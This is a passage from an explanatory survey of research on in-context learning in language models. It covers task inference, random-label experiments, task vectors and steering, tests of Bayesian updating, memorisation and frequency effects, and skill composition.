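In some versions of GINC, the first few examples lowered accuracy and later ones restored it. GPT-3 showed the same pattern on LAMBADA, where it did worse with one example than with none. The researchers guess that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt interferes with the model's predictions until the examples supply enough evidence to make up for it.

### Authors and kinds of document

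The hidden variable can also be something other than a task, such as the author or the kind of document (a quiz or a forum thread, for example). If a text contains several spelling mistakes, its author will probably make more, so a good predictor should give misspelled words a higher probability.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that training a model to predict text rewards it for inferring the writer's beliefs and goals. The training text comes from many people who contradict one another, so the model as a whole needn't have consistent beliefs, but it can represent the beliefs of a likely author of the text so far. The essay "Simulators" (2022), published under the pseudonym janus, similarly compared a language model to a simulator that can run many characters. On this view, attributing a character's goals or knowledge to the model itself is a mistake.

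Author inference, unlike plain task inference, predicts that errors in a prompt's examples may lead a model to give a wrong answer even when it could have produced the right one. Arithmetic examples with errors still identify the task as arithmetic, but they also suggest a careless author, so the most probable continuation may be another wrong answer.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the examples in a few-shot prompt often help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one. They reported that simple prompts with no examples could match or beat few-shot prompts. If a better description can replace the examples, the examples probably weren't teaching the skill. But this argument applies only to tasks that someone can describe in terms familiar from the training text.

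### Examples with random labels

If examples only locate a task, their answers shouldn't have to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and multiple-choice questions. They gave six language models, among them the base version of GPT-3, sixteen examples per prompt. In one condition the examples had correct labels. In another, each label was chosen at random from the possible ones, so a film review that praised the acting might be labelled "negative".

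Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most cases, the models still did clearly better than with no examples. Adding more than eight examples raised scores little, whether the labels were correct or random. Both findings fit a model that recognises a familiar task and then relies on what it learned in training.

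The researchers then changed other parts of the prompt to find out what the examples did contribute:

- **Input text:** Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried.
- **Set of labels:** Random English words in place of the real labels cost 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. It made little difference when they used the models in reverse, to score how well each label predicted the text.
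- **Format:** Listing only the inputs, or only the labels, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

In the model of Xie and colleagues, the kind of text, the possible answers and the format are all evidence about the concept, so their importance supports task inference. Min and colleagues say that whether models learn new tasks from the prompt depends on what counts as learning. Their results suggest that models don't if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, but models do learn if it includes adapting to those three features.

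However, averages over many datasets can hide large differences between them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a hate-speech dataset on which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored about 80 points higher with correct labels than with labels that were all wrong. In the paper's own set-up, each one-point drop in the percentage of correct labels lowered accuracy by up to 0.31 points on average across 17 classification datasets. On individual datasets, the effect ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 points. The labels mattered least where the model did little better than guessing, since its accuracy could hardly fall further.

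Labels that are all wrong are also a harder test than random labels. With two possible labels, random ones are right half the time, so they don't consistently fit any other rule. Even a model that fits a rule to these examples would have no good alternative to the familiar task.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, added a condition to separate the two abilities. They replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all hints about the task from the prompt. Recognising the task is then not enough, because the model must learn from the example pairs whether 0 or 1 stands for "positive". The researchers tested models of several sizes from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 datasets.

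With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of examples rose. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from more examples, while large ones improved steeply. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well when the labels were numbers as when they were the natural labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion weights, so the earlier result depended partly on model size.

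This doesn't rule out task inference in large models. Pan and colleagues say a model might map the new pattern back to concepts from training, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. For example, sorting reviews by sentiment and using 0 and 1 as codes for two categories are both familiar tasks, and only their combination is new.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reported mixed results. The models in its experiments used the labels and could learn some new tasks from the prompt, but preferences from training persisted no matter how many examples contradicted them. A simple Bayesian account has trouble explaining this persistence, because enough consistent evidence should overcome even a strong prior if the alternative task has any prior probability. The models also gave more weight to the labels nearest the query,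 although the order of the examples carried no information.

The balance between recognising and learning may shift during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at successive stages of next-token training. They found that the two competed, and that in-context learning tended to be worse when the competition was stronger. A single score for a model therefore probably combines the two abilities.

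### A task as a pattern of activations

If a model works out the task before it answers, its activations should contain a representation of the task that doesn't depend on the query. In 2023, two groups found such representations, which one called task vectors and the other called function vectors.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the simpler method. They ran a model on a prompt with several examples and an unrelated query, and saved the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the activations at the same place with the saved ones. Any information about the task therefore had to come from the saved activations. If these came from a prompt about opposites, a model given only "early" should tend to answer "late".

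Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, each performing its own attention operation. They averaged the output of every head over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted each average into prompts with shuffled answers, where the model normally failed, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the few heads with the largest effect. Adding it to the activations at the end of a new prompt could make the model perform the task, even when the prompt contained no examples or had a different layout. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues count this as evidence that a small number of heads transport what the model has extracted from the examples.

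Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, measured how compact the information about the task is. They used Llama-3-8B, whose main activations consist of 4,096 numbers per token, and gave it prompts whose examples all illustrated one factual relation. They also made corrupted prompts whose examples no longer agreed on a relation, which reduced accuracy. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions from the run on the intact prompt into the run on the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the remaining dimensions restored none. When they inserted the dimensions from a prompt about a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. Random sets of dimensions of the same size had little effect.

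These experiments are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and tasks. But Tang and colleagues caution that copying a subspace can steer a model without revealing what the model normally uses, and they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. More importantly for the dispute over learning, a compact task representation is compatible with both sides, because a model that had just fitted a new rule to the examples would also need to store the rule somewhere before applying it to the query.

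### Examples and steering on one scale

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make a steering vector, researchers commonly average the activations over prompts of one kind and subtract the average over prompts of a contrasting kind. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a concept's prior, while examples supply evidence for it. The two should then add up in the logarithm of the odds:

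log odds of the concept = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The other numbers are constants that the researchers fit to a model's behaviour. Every example counts equally if α is 0, and later examples count less if α is larger.

In the word-pair example, b is −4.6 and γ is 2.3. With α at 0, "give the opposite" reaches even odds after two examples. With α at 0.5, it takes four examples, or one if a steering vector adds 2.3 to the log odds. The formula also explains why behaviour can change abruptly. As the log odds rise steadily, the probability hardly moves at first, climbs quickly around 50% and then flattens out.

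The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model saw up to 128 examples of a character answering yes-or-no questions about itself, then had to answer a new one. One character was psychopathic, and another believed that life has no meaning. This task is close to author inference, since the examples reveal who is supposed to be speaking. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five characters. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before it was more likely than not to answer in character, with a correlation of 0.97.

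The formula fits impressively well for one so simple, but it describes averages over many prompts and allows only two possibilities: the character is present or absent. The model had also been through later training, which tends to suppress such characters, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain the low starting odds. The discount on later examples also needs an explanation. If the examples were independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule would give each the same weight on average, and α would be 0. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier experiments had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that.

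### Testing for Bayesian updating

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) chose the martingale property as a requirement that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a predictor generates imaginary data and then predicts from the longer sequence, its prediction must stay the same on average, because the imaginary data contain no new information.

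The two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, illustrate this. After one head, the best predictor gives heads a probability of 0.82 on the second toss. Suppose it generates the second toss itself. In 82% of cases it generates heads, and its probability of heads on the third toss rises to 0.89. In the other 18% it generates tails, and the probability falls to 0.50. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82, exactly as before.

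The researchers gave language models sequences of simulated coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, or short patient records, and had the models continue them. After 50 real tosses, most models met the requirement over the next 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on a fairly short continuation, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. The researchers also tested whether the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank at the Bayesian rate as they received more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to that rate.

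Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results count against the claim that these models treat examples as interchangeable evidence about a fixed rule, but less against the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which each token depends on those before it. A Bayesian predictor trained on text where order matters could reasonably assign some probability to order mattering in a list of coin tosses too, and its predictions could then drift.

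Small errors also add up over a long continuation. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it would make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues kept their continuations short and removed outliers for this reason, so accumulated errors can't easily explain the bell-curve failures. Later training may partly explain the remaining failures. GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the coin tosses, and the researchers suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason.

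### What "Bayesian" leaves open

A different objection is that the Bayesian account is too easy to satisfy. Any model that gives consistent probabilities to whole texts can be described as Bayesian if each possible document is treated as a separate concept. The prior on each concept is then the probability of that document, and the prompt rules out all documents that begin differently. This description reproduces the model's predictions exactly, whether the model memorises, copies or reasons, so it doesn't explain those predictions. The equivalence is less trivial for data whose order doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, any predictor that ignores order is equivalent to one that infers a hidden parameter.

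The reply is that a Bayesian account can be tested once it specifies the concepts and their priors. GINC specified both, and the theory could have failed there, for example if the network had performed well on the new concepts. The formula for examples and steering could also have mispredicted the tipping points. The martingale test shows that even a fairly general Bayesian claim can conflict with the data.

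None of this identifies a mechanism. The LSTMs and transformers trained on GINC both behaved roughly as the theory predicts, although they process text in different ways. Bigelow and colleagues leave open what algorithm carries out the updating, and treat the Bayesian model as a description of behaviour that a mechanism would have to reproduce. Function vectors supply part of a mechanism, since they show where a model holds the selected task, but they don't show the model weighing that task against others, as the formula requires.

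How much task inference can explain also depends on which concepts the model is assumed to have. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might have separable parts, such as content and a general operation like copying or reordering, so that a model could infer a combination it had never encountered. Task inference could then explain "HAJAG". If the concepts also included every rule that assigns endings by some property of a word, then settling on size in the "-mo" and "-ti" list would be task inference too, and this explanation would barely differ from the claim that the model learned the rule from the examples. The two explanations make different predictions only if the model's concepts are limited to tasks that the training text contained.

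## Recalling memorised text and patterns

A model that recognises a task from its training must have stored something about that task. According to the recall explanation, what it stored is enough to account for its answers, even on prompts that look new. Researchers use "memorisation" for at least three versions of this claim, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### What a model might have stored

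The simplest possibility is that the training text contained the question and its answer, and the model memorised them. If so, the model should fail when someone changes a detail of the question, and a model trained without the relevant documents should fail on the original question. This kind of memorisation can explain success only when nothing in the prompt is new.

A model may instead have stored statistics about which words tend to occur near each other. Suppose a program continues the list "dog anjing, cat kucing, elephant" by scoring how strongly each candidate word is associated with the words in the prompt, then adding up the scores:

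| Candidate | Association with "elephant" | Association with "anjing" and "kucing" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gajah | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| kuda (horse) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| trunk | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The program picks "gajah", although nothing in it represents translation. A slightly more elaborate program might even handle some new instances, such as connecting "pangolin" with "trenggiling" when no document pairs them but both words occur near the animal's scientific name. Its accuracy should depend on how often the words occur. Associations between whole words contain no information about spelling, so they can't produce "HAJAG".

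The third possibility is a stored procedure, a template or method with blanks that the model can fill in, such as "the Indonesian for X is Y" or the steps of column addition. A model that relies on one should do about equally well whatever goes in the blanks, provided it can handle each filler, and should do worse when the method itself changes. Stored procedures easily cover new instances, but they cover new combinations of steps only if the model can also join procedures. To get the endings "-mo" and "-ti" right, a model would need a procedure as general as "find the property that separates the two groups", which is hard to distinguish from a learning algorithm.

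### Common numbers and rare ones

Brown and colleagues found very few of GPT-3's addition problems in its training text, which counts against stored items but not against stored statistics. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested the second possibility with GPT-J and two smaller models. All three had learned from the Pile, a public text collection, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They then calculated a performance gap:

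gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points for the first number in the problem. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Its accuracy on problems beginning with 24 and with 23 differed by more than 20 points. The model had seen all of these numbers often, since even the "rare" ones appeared on the order of millions of times.

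The researchers also replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples. When the number of examples increased from two to sixteen, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the gap also rose, from 18.1 to 38.5 points. The extra examples therefore helped most with common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues take such increases as further evidence that patterns in the training text influence the model's answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap, so the gap has room to grow as the model improves.

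Converting decades to years was an exception. With sixteen examples, GPT-J got every conversion right and the gap was zero, while it scored 56.7% on converting years to months, with a gap of 58.7 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number, so the model may have applied the same simple procedure to common and rare numbers.

Common numbers differ from rare ones in more than frequency. People often write 10, 20 and 50 because they count in tens, and these numbers are also easy to multiply by. Razeghi's team make no causal claim and accept that they may not have eliminated every such confounder.

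### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, so it is a good test of whether a model's accuracy depends on the wording of the answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written with a shift of 13. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site. When the researchers swapped in unlikely words and shuffled the word order, accuracy fell to 13%.

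They explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) is proportional to p(input | output) × p(output)

The first factor is how well a possible answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how likely the answer is as text. For a model that decoded the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. But suppose an imperfect model scores "owl" as fitting the coded letters nine times as well as "own", while "own" is a hundred times as likely to end the sentence. The product is then about 11 times as high for "own". GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl" in this way when the correct answer was a question about people building "a bridge of their owl".

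This kind of error shows that the model was unsure of the decoding, but not that it lacked a method for decoding. When handwriting is hard to read, people also rely more on which words would make sense.

The comparison between different shifts is stronger evidence of recall. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, at least 50% with a shift of 13, and below 3% with every other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. Tutorials tend to use 1 and 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Each prompt stated the shift and included an example, so a model with a general procedure for moving letters should have done about as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3. GPT-4 scored only 2% with a shift of 2. With a shift of 10, it sometimes ignored the message and wrote a famous quotation, such as "To be, or not to be".

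Other tasks showed the same preference for common versions. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Common version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a word from the letters of other words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Applying a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

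The last row is a useful control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted about equally well in both, so sorting in reverse is not difficult in itself.

McCoy and colleagues claim that uncommon tasks and answers are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them. Their simple prompts didn't ask the models to write out their working, although doing so often improves accuracy. Both models had also been trained further after learning to predict the next token.

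In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared: o1 scored 100% on joining first letters and 99.9% on joining second letters, though it used far more tokens on the latter. The difference returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Training on reasoning had therefore made the model much better at rare tasks without removing its bias towards likely text.

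More recent models also do worse when a problem departs from a familiar form. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), average accuracy was 0.96 on standard probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones, many of which needed only elementary concepts. Models generally did better on the counterintuitive problems with explicit reasoning turned on. Counterintuitive problems mislead people too, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure recall alone.

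### Familiar tasks with altered rules

One way to test whether a model has stored a narrow procedure is to change only one rule of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic and chess. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 = 61. In base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten, 5 + 6 leaves a 2 and carries a 1, so the answer is 62. A model that has stored "carry at ten" will output 61 in both cases, but one that has stored "carry at the base" can get both right.

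A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers asked easier questions that depended on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually answered these correctly. It still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones, as did GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

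Common alterations reduced performance less than rare ones. Every model did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When asked to place chords on a retuned guitar, GPT-4 did best with the most popular alternative tuning. When judging whether a conclusion followed from some premises, the models were more often right if the premises were true in the real world, although an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its premises are true.

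Yet the models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks. Their accuracy on the ordinary and altered versions also tended to rise and fall together as the researchers varied the difficulty. We would not expect either pattern from models that relied entirely on stored answers to the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together.

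Adding more worked examples to the prompt, up to sixteen, narrowed the gap between GPT-4's performance on addition in base 10 and in bases 9, 11 and 16. The gap remained substantial, however, and the improvement was levelling off.

It is uncertain how much of the drop is due to recall. Some altered tasks may be harder for anyone, which would make the models look more dependent on recall than they are. For example, base 11 has an extra digit, and finding a note in a melody that has moved to another key can take two steps instead of one. But the web presumably contains some base-9 arithmetic, so the models may have had relevant material to recall even for the altered versions.

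### Examples that bring back a dataset

Recall can also explain why examples in a prompt help. Many test datasets are public, and copies may be in the training text. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) examined how much of such a dataset a model reproduces when its prompt contains other items from it. With about 25 examples, models reproduced a significant amount in most cases. The texts of the examples mattered most, and their labels contributed little. With more examples, the amount reproduced stayed roughly constant, but near-exact matches gradually became exact.

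Where adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy over zero-shot, the improvement correlated very strongly with the share of the dataset the model could reproduce. Few-shot prompts outperformed zero-shot prompts particularly when that share was about 40% or more.

This suggests a version of task inference in which the examples identify a particular dataset instead of a general task. It would also explain why the labels mattered little in Min and colleagues' experiments, since a model could recognise a dataset from its film reviews even if their labels were wrong. But the correlation doesn't show that recall caused the improvement. A dataset that appears often on the web probably concerns a familiar kind of task, so both recall and familiarity with the task could help the model. Stored datasets also can't explain gains on tasks that researchers invented after training, or on random-token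 tasks whose items have no counterpart in the training text.

### Frequency effects without pure recall

A model can reason the same way about rare and common terms and still do worse with the rare ones, if it makes more mistakes with them. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should do about as well with both, but this holds only for a perfect procedure. Even a modest difference in reliability grows when a task takes several steps. Suppose a model decodes a word one letter at a time and gets each letter right 95% of the time with a familiar cipher and 80% of the time with an unfamiliar one. It will get a whole seven-letter word right 70% of the time with the familiar cipher (0.95⁷) and only 21% of the time with the unfamiliar one (0.80⁷).

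A correlation between accuracy and frequency is therefore not enough to show that a model only recalls. A more informative test uses a task whose most common case is also the hardest. Among shift ciphers, 13 is the most common shift and also requires the most counting. Undoing a shift of n takes the smaller of n and 26 − n steps, because one can undo a larger shift by going forwards. For example, moving each letter forward by one place undoes a shift of 25. Accuracy should be highest around 13 if the model recalls, and lowest there if it uses a procedure that sometimes fails.

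Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found both recall and step-by-step decoding in the same models. They prompted GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings letter by letter, using all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. Writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy from zero at most shifts to an average of 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift increased towards 12 and recovered for the largest shifts, as expected of an unreliable procedure that can move through the alphabet in either direction. But accuracy spiked at a shift of 13, which only recall would explain.

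The written working also gave some indication of how recall and procedure interact. With common words and a shift of 13, GPT-4 made a mistake in the letters but still gave the right final answer in 55 cases out of 100, compared with 34 for a shift of 4. For unlikely strings, this happened in 19 cases with a shift of 13 and 1 with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has memorised how to get directly from coded text to the answer for the common shift of 13, and can do this when the working goes wrong. GPT-4 also seems to repair errors by choosing a likely word, since the numbers are higher for common words.

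However, GPT-4 did not rely on recall alone. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without written steps, so it depended on the letters it wrote. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. These results come from a single task and from models that had further training after pretraining, but they refute both the claim that the models only recall and the claim that they follow the rule exactly.

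### Removing patterns from the training text

Changing a model's training text can also show what the model relies on. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested whether models learn to use examples in a prompt by training on parallel structures, which are phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. These include "dog anjing, cat kucing" and a paragraph that describes several cities in sentences of the same form. Removing parallel structures from real training data significantly reduced in-context learning. They mattered more than repeated word sequences or links between distant parts of a text.

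This supports the conjecture of Radford and colleagues that ordinary text contains unlabelled demonstrations of tasks. It doesn't settle whether models store particular templates from the parallel structures or learn a general ability to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The largest models had only 1.5 billion weights, most of the test tasks were fairly simple, and the researchers did not train any models from scratch.

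### Tracing answers back to documents

Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. For a training document and an answer, the influence is

influence = −∇loss(document)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(answer)

Each ∇loss term lists the slope of a loss with respect to each of the model's weights. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as those weights change. The result approximates how the loss on the answer would change if the document counted slightly more in training. A negative result means that the document makes the answer more probable.

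Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this approach on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, as they would if they were retrieving separate facts. But a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

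This is fairly direct evidence that the models relied on stored procedures rather than stored items, at least in these mathematical tasks. If the models had looked up each answer, different problems should have drawn on different documents, as the factual questions did. A model that learns a method from worked solutions and applies it to new numbers has both relied on its training text and generalised, so "memorisation" is an imprecise word for what it does. Ruis and colleagues describe the models' approach as a generalisable strategy, unlike retrieval. Their evidence consists of estimates over a sample of the training text, which they did not confirm by retraining.

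More recent work did include retraining, though only with small models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contribute most to the copying circuits known as induction heads. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or meaningless repeated strings. The researchers then retrained models with 14 million to 160 million weights. When they removed high-influence samples, making up at most 10% of all samples, the heads developed later or less strongly. When they repeated those samples, the heads developed faster. Removing or repeating randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The models' in-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

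However, the retrained models eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads also continued to develop somewhat when the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the samples from training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential samples mainly determine how fast the heads form, and that the heads arise from the training text as a whole. By contrast, a model can't learn an isolated fact from a training text that no longer contains it. The copying ability therefore isn't a memory of particular documents, although some help far more than others. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the researchers only inspected the influential samples, because retraining would have cost too much.

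In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract, algorithmic data and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training, and what the models learned from it complemented what they learned from the standard data. Since the abstract data deliberately avoided meaningful content, memorised sentences and facts can't explain the benefit. The models must have carried over something more like a procedure, or a better starting point for learning one. But they went on to train on the ordinary data, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have applied those procedures to an unfamiliar task without further training.

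## Combining familiar operations into new tasks

To write "HAJAG", a model has to combine three procedures it may have stored, for translating, reversing and capitalising. According to the composition explanation, the model recalls each procedure but can combine them even if no training document does. Evidence that models rely on stored procedures, such as answers traced back to training documents, is therefore compatible with this explanation. A model that can reliably do each part alone but fails at the whole task would be evidence against the explanation.

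Operations can combine in sequence, with each one working on the result of the last, as in "HAJAG". They can also combine as a mixture, when a single text has to meet several requirements at once. An early mistake in a sequence usually spoils everything after it, but a text can fail one requirement in a mixture and still meet the others. For example, a paragraph with a bad metaphor can still contain a good joke.

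### More combinations than sentences

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 skills. The number of different sets of four is

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 = 41,417,124,750

or about 41 billion. There are about 8.3 trillion sets of five. For comparison, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has at most 50 billion sentences. If each sentence illustrated one set of four skills, chosen at random, about 30% of the sets would never appear. With sets of five, more than 99% would be missing.

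This arithmetic is less decisive than it looks because the result depends heavily on how much text counts as one example. A long paragraph that uses twenty skills contains 4,845 sets of four. Skills also don't occur at random. Common skills tend to appear together, so the training text covers their combinations many times and leaves out combinations of rare ones. To argue that a particular output is new, researchers need to estimate how often the skills it combines occur.

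### A test with random sets of skills

Yu and colleagues made such an estimate for their test. They listed 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question, they picked a topic and k skills at random and asked a model for a short text about the topic that illustrated all the skills. One question asked for a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics in three sentences about duelling. GPT-4 answered as a duellist boasting that victory was as certain as the fall of an object. The researchers also took the test themselves and needed more than seven minutes on average for a question with four skills.

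These are the results with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full marks | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, average share of the skills shown | 96% | 88% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, full marks | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), full marks | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 got full marks much less often as the number of skills grew, but the share of skills it illustrated hardly fell beyond three skills. If it had an independent 84% chance of getting each skill right, it would get all six right 35% of the time, not far above its actual rate of 29%. Most of the decline could therefore come from a modest chance of failure on each skill, without any special difficulty in combining them. The comparison is rough because the scores count the best of three attempts.

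To check whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, the researchers estimated how many sentences in RedPajama would contain a given combination of skills and topic:

expected matches = (frequency of a skill)ᵏ × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences)

With the 17 most common skills removed, the upper estimates were that a skill appears in 1.44% of sentences, that a topic appears in 0.22%, and that the collection has 50 billion sentences. This gives an average of 0.07 matching sentences for each combination of five skills and a topic, so the collection can contain at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill questions in this harder version, which also gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned its name. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination in the collection, more than a third of its successes were on new combinations. With six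 skills, it got full marks on 8% of questions, while the collection can contain at most 0.1% of the combinations.

The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If sets of five skills appeared together twice as often as the formula implies, copying could account for all of GPT-4's successes with five skills. Sets of six would have to appear about 80 times as often. GPT-4's training text is also secret and may be much larger than RedPajama. If it were ten times larger, the result for six skills would still hold, but the result for five would not. GPT-4 also had further training after next-token prediction, so the test shows that it could combine skills in new ways, but not that next-token prediction alone taught it to.

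### Lower loss and larger sets of skills

The test came partly from a theory about why training might produce this ability. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. In one of their examples, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs some grammar, a grasp of causes and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

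They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. For a family of models called Chinchilla it is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.61, which is the randomness of the text itself. The rest is excess loss, and it roughly halves when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on simple comprehension questions closely follow its excess loss.

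Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, makes mistakes on 5%. If we join the passages in random pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the joined passages, which is the smaller model's error rate on single passages. The joined passages also contain random pairs of skills, just as the single passages contain random skills. Any guarantee about the smaller model's competence at single skills therefore applies to the larger model's competence at pairs. After another tenfold increase in model size and text, it applies to sets of four. The guarantee comes from random graph theory, which shows that if skills are spread randomly over passages, only a few skills can have much more than their share of the mistakes, however the mistakes are distributed.

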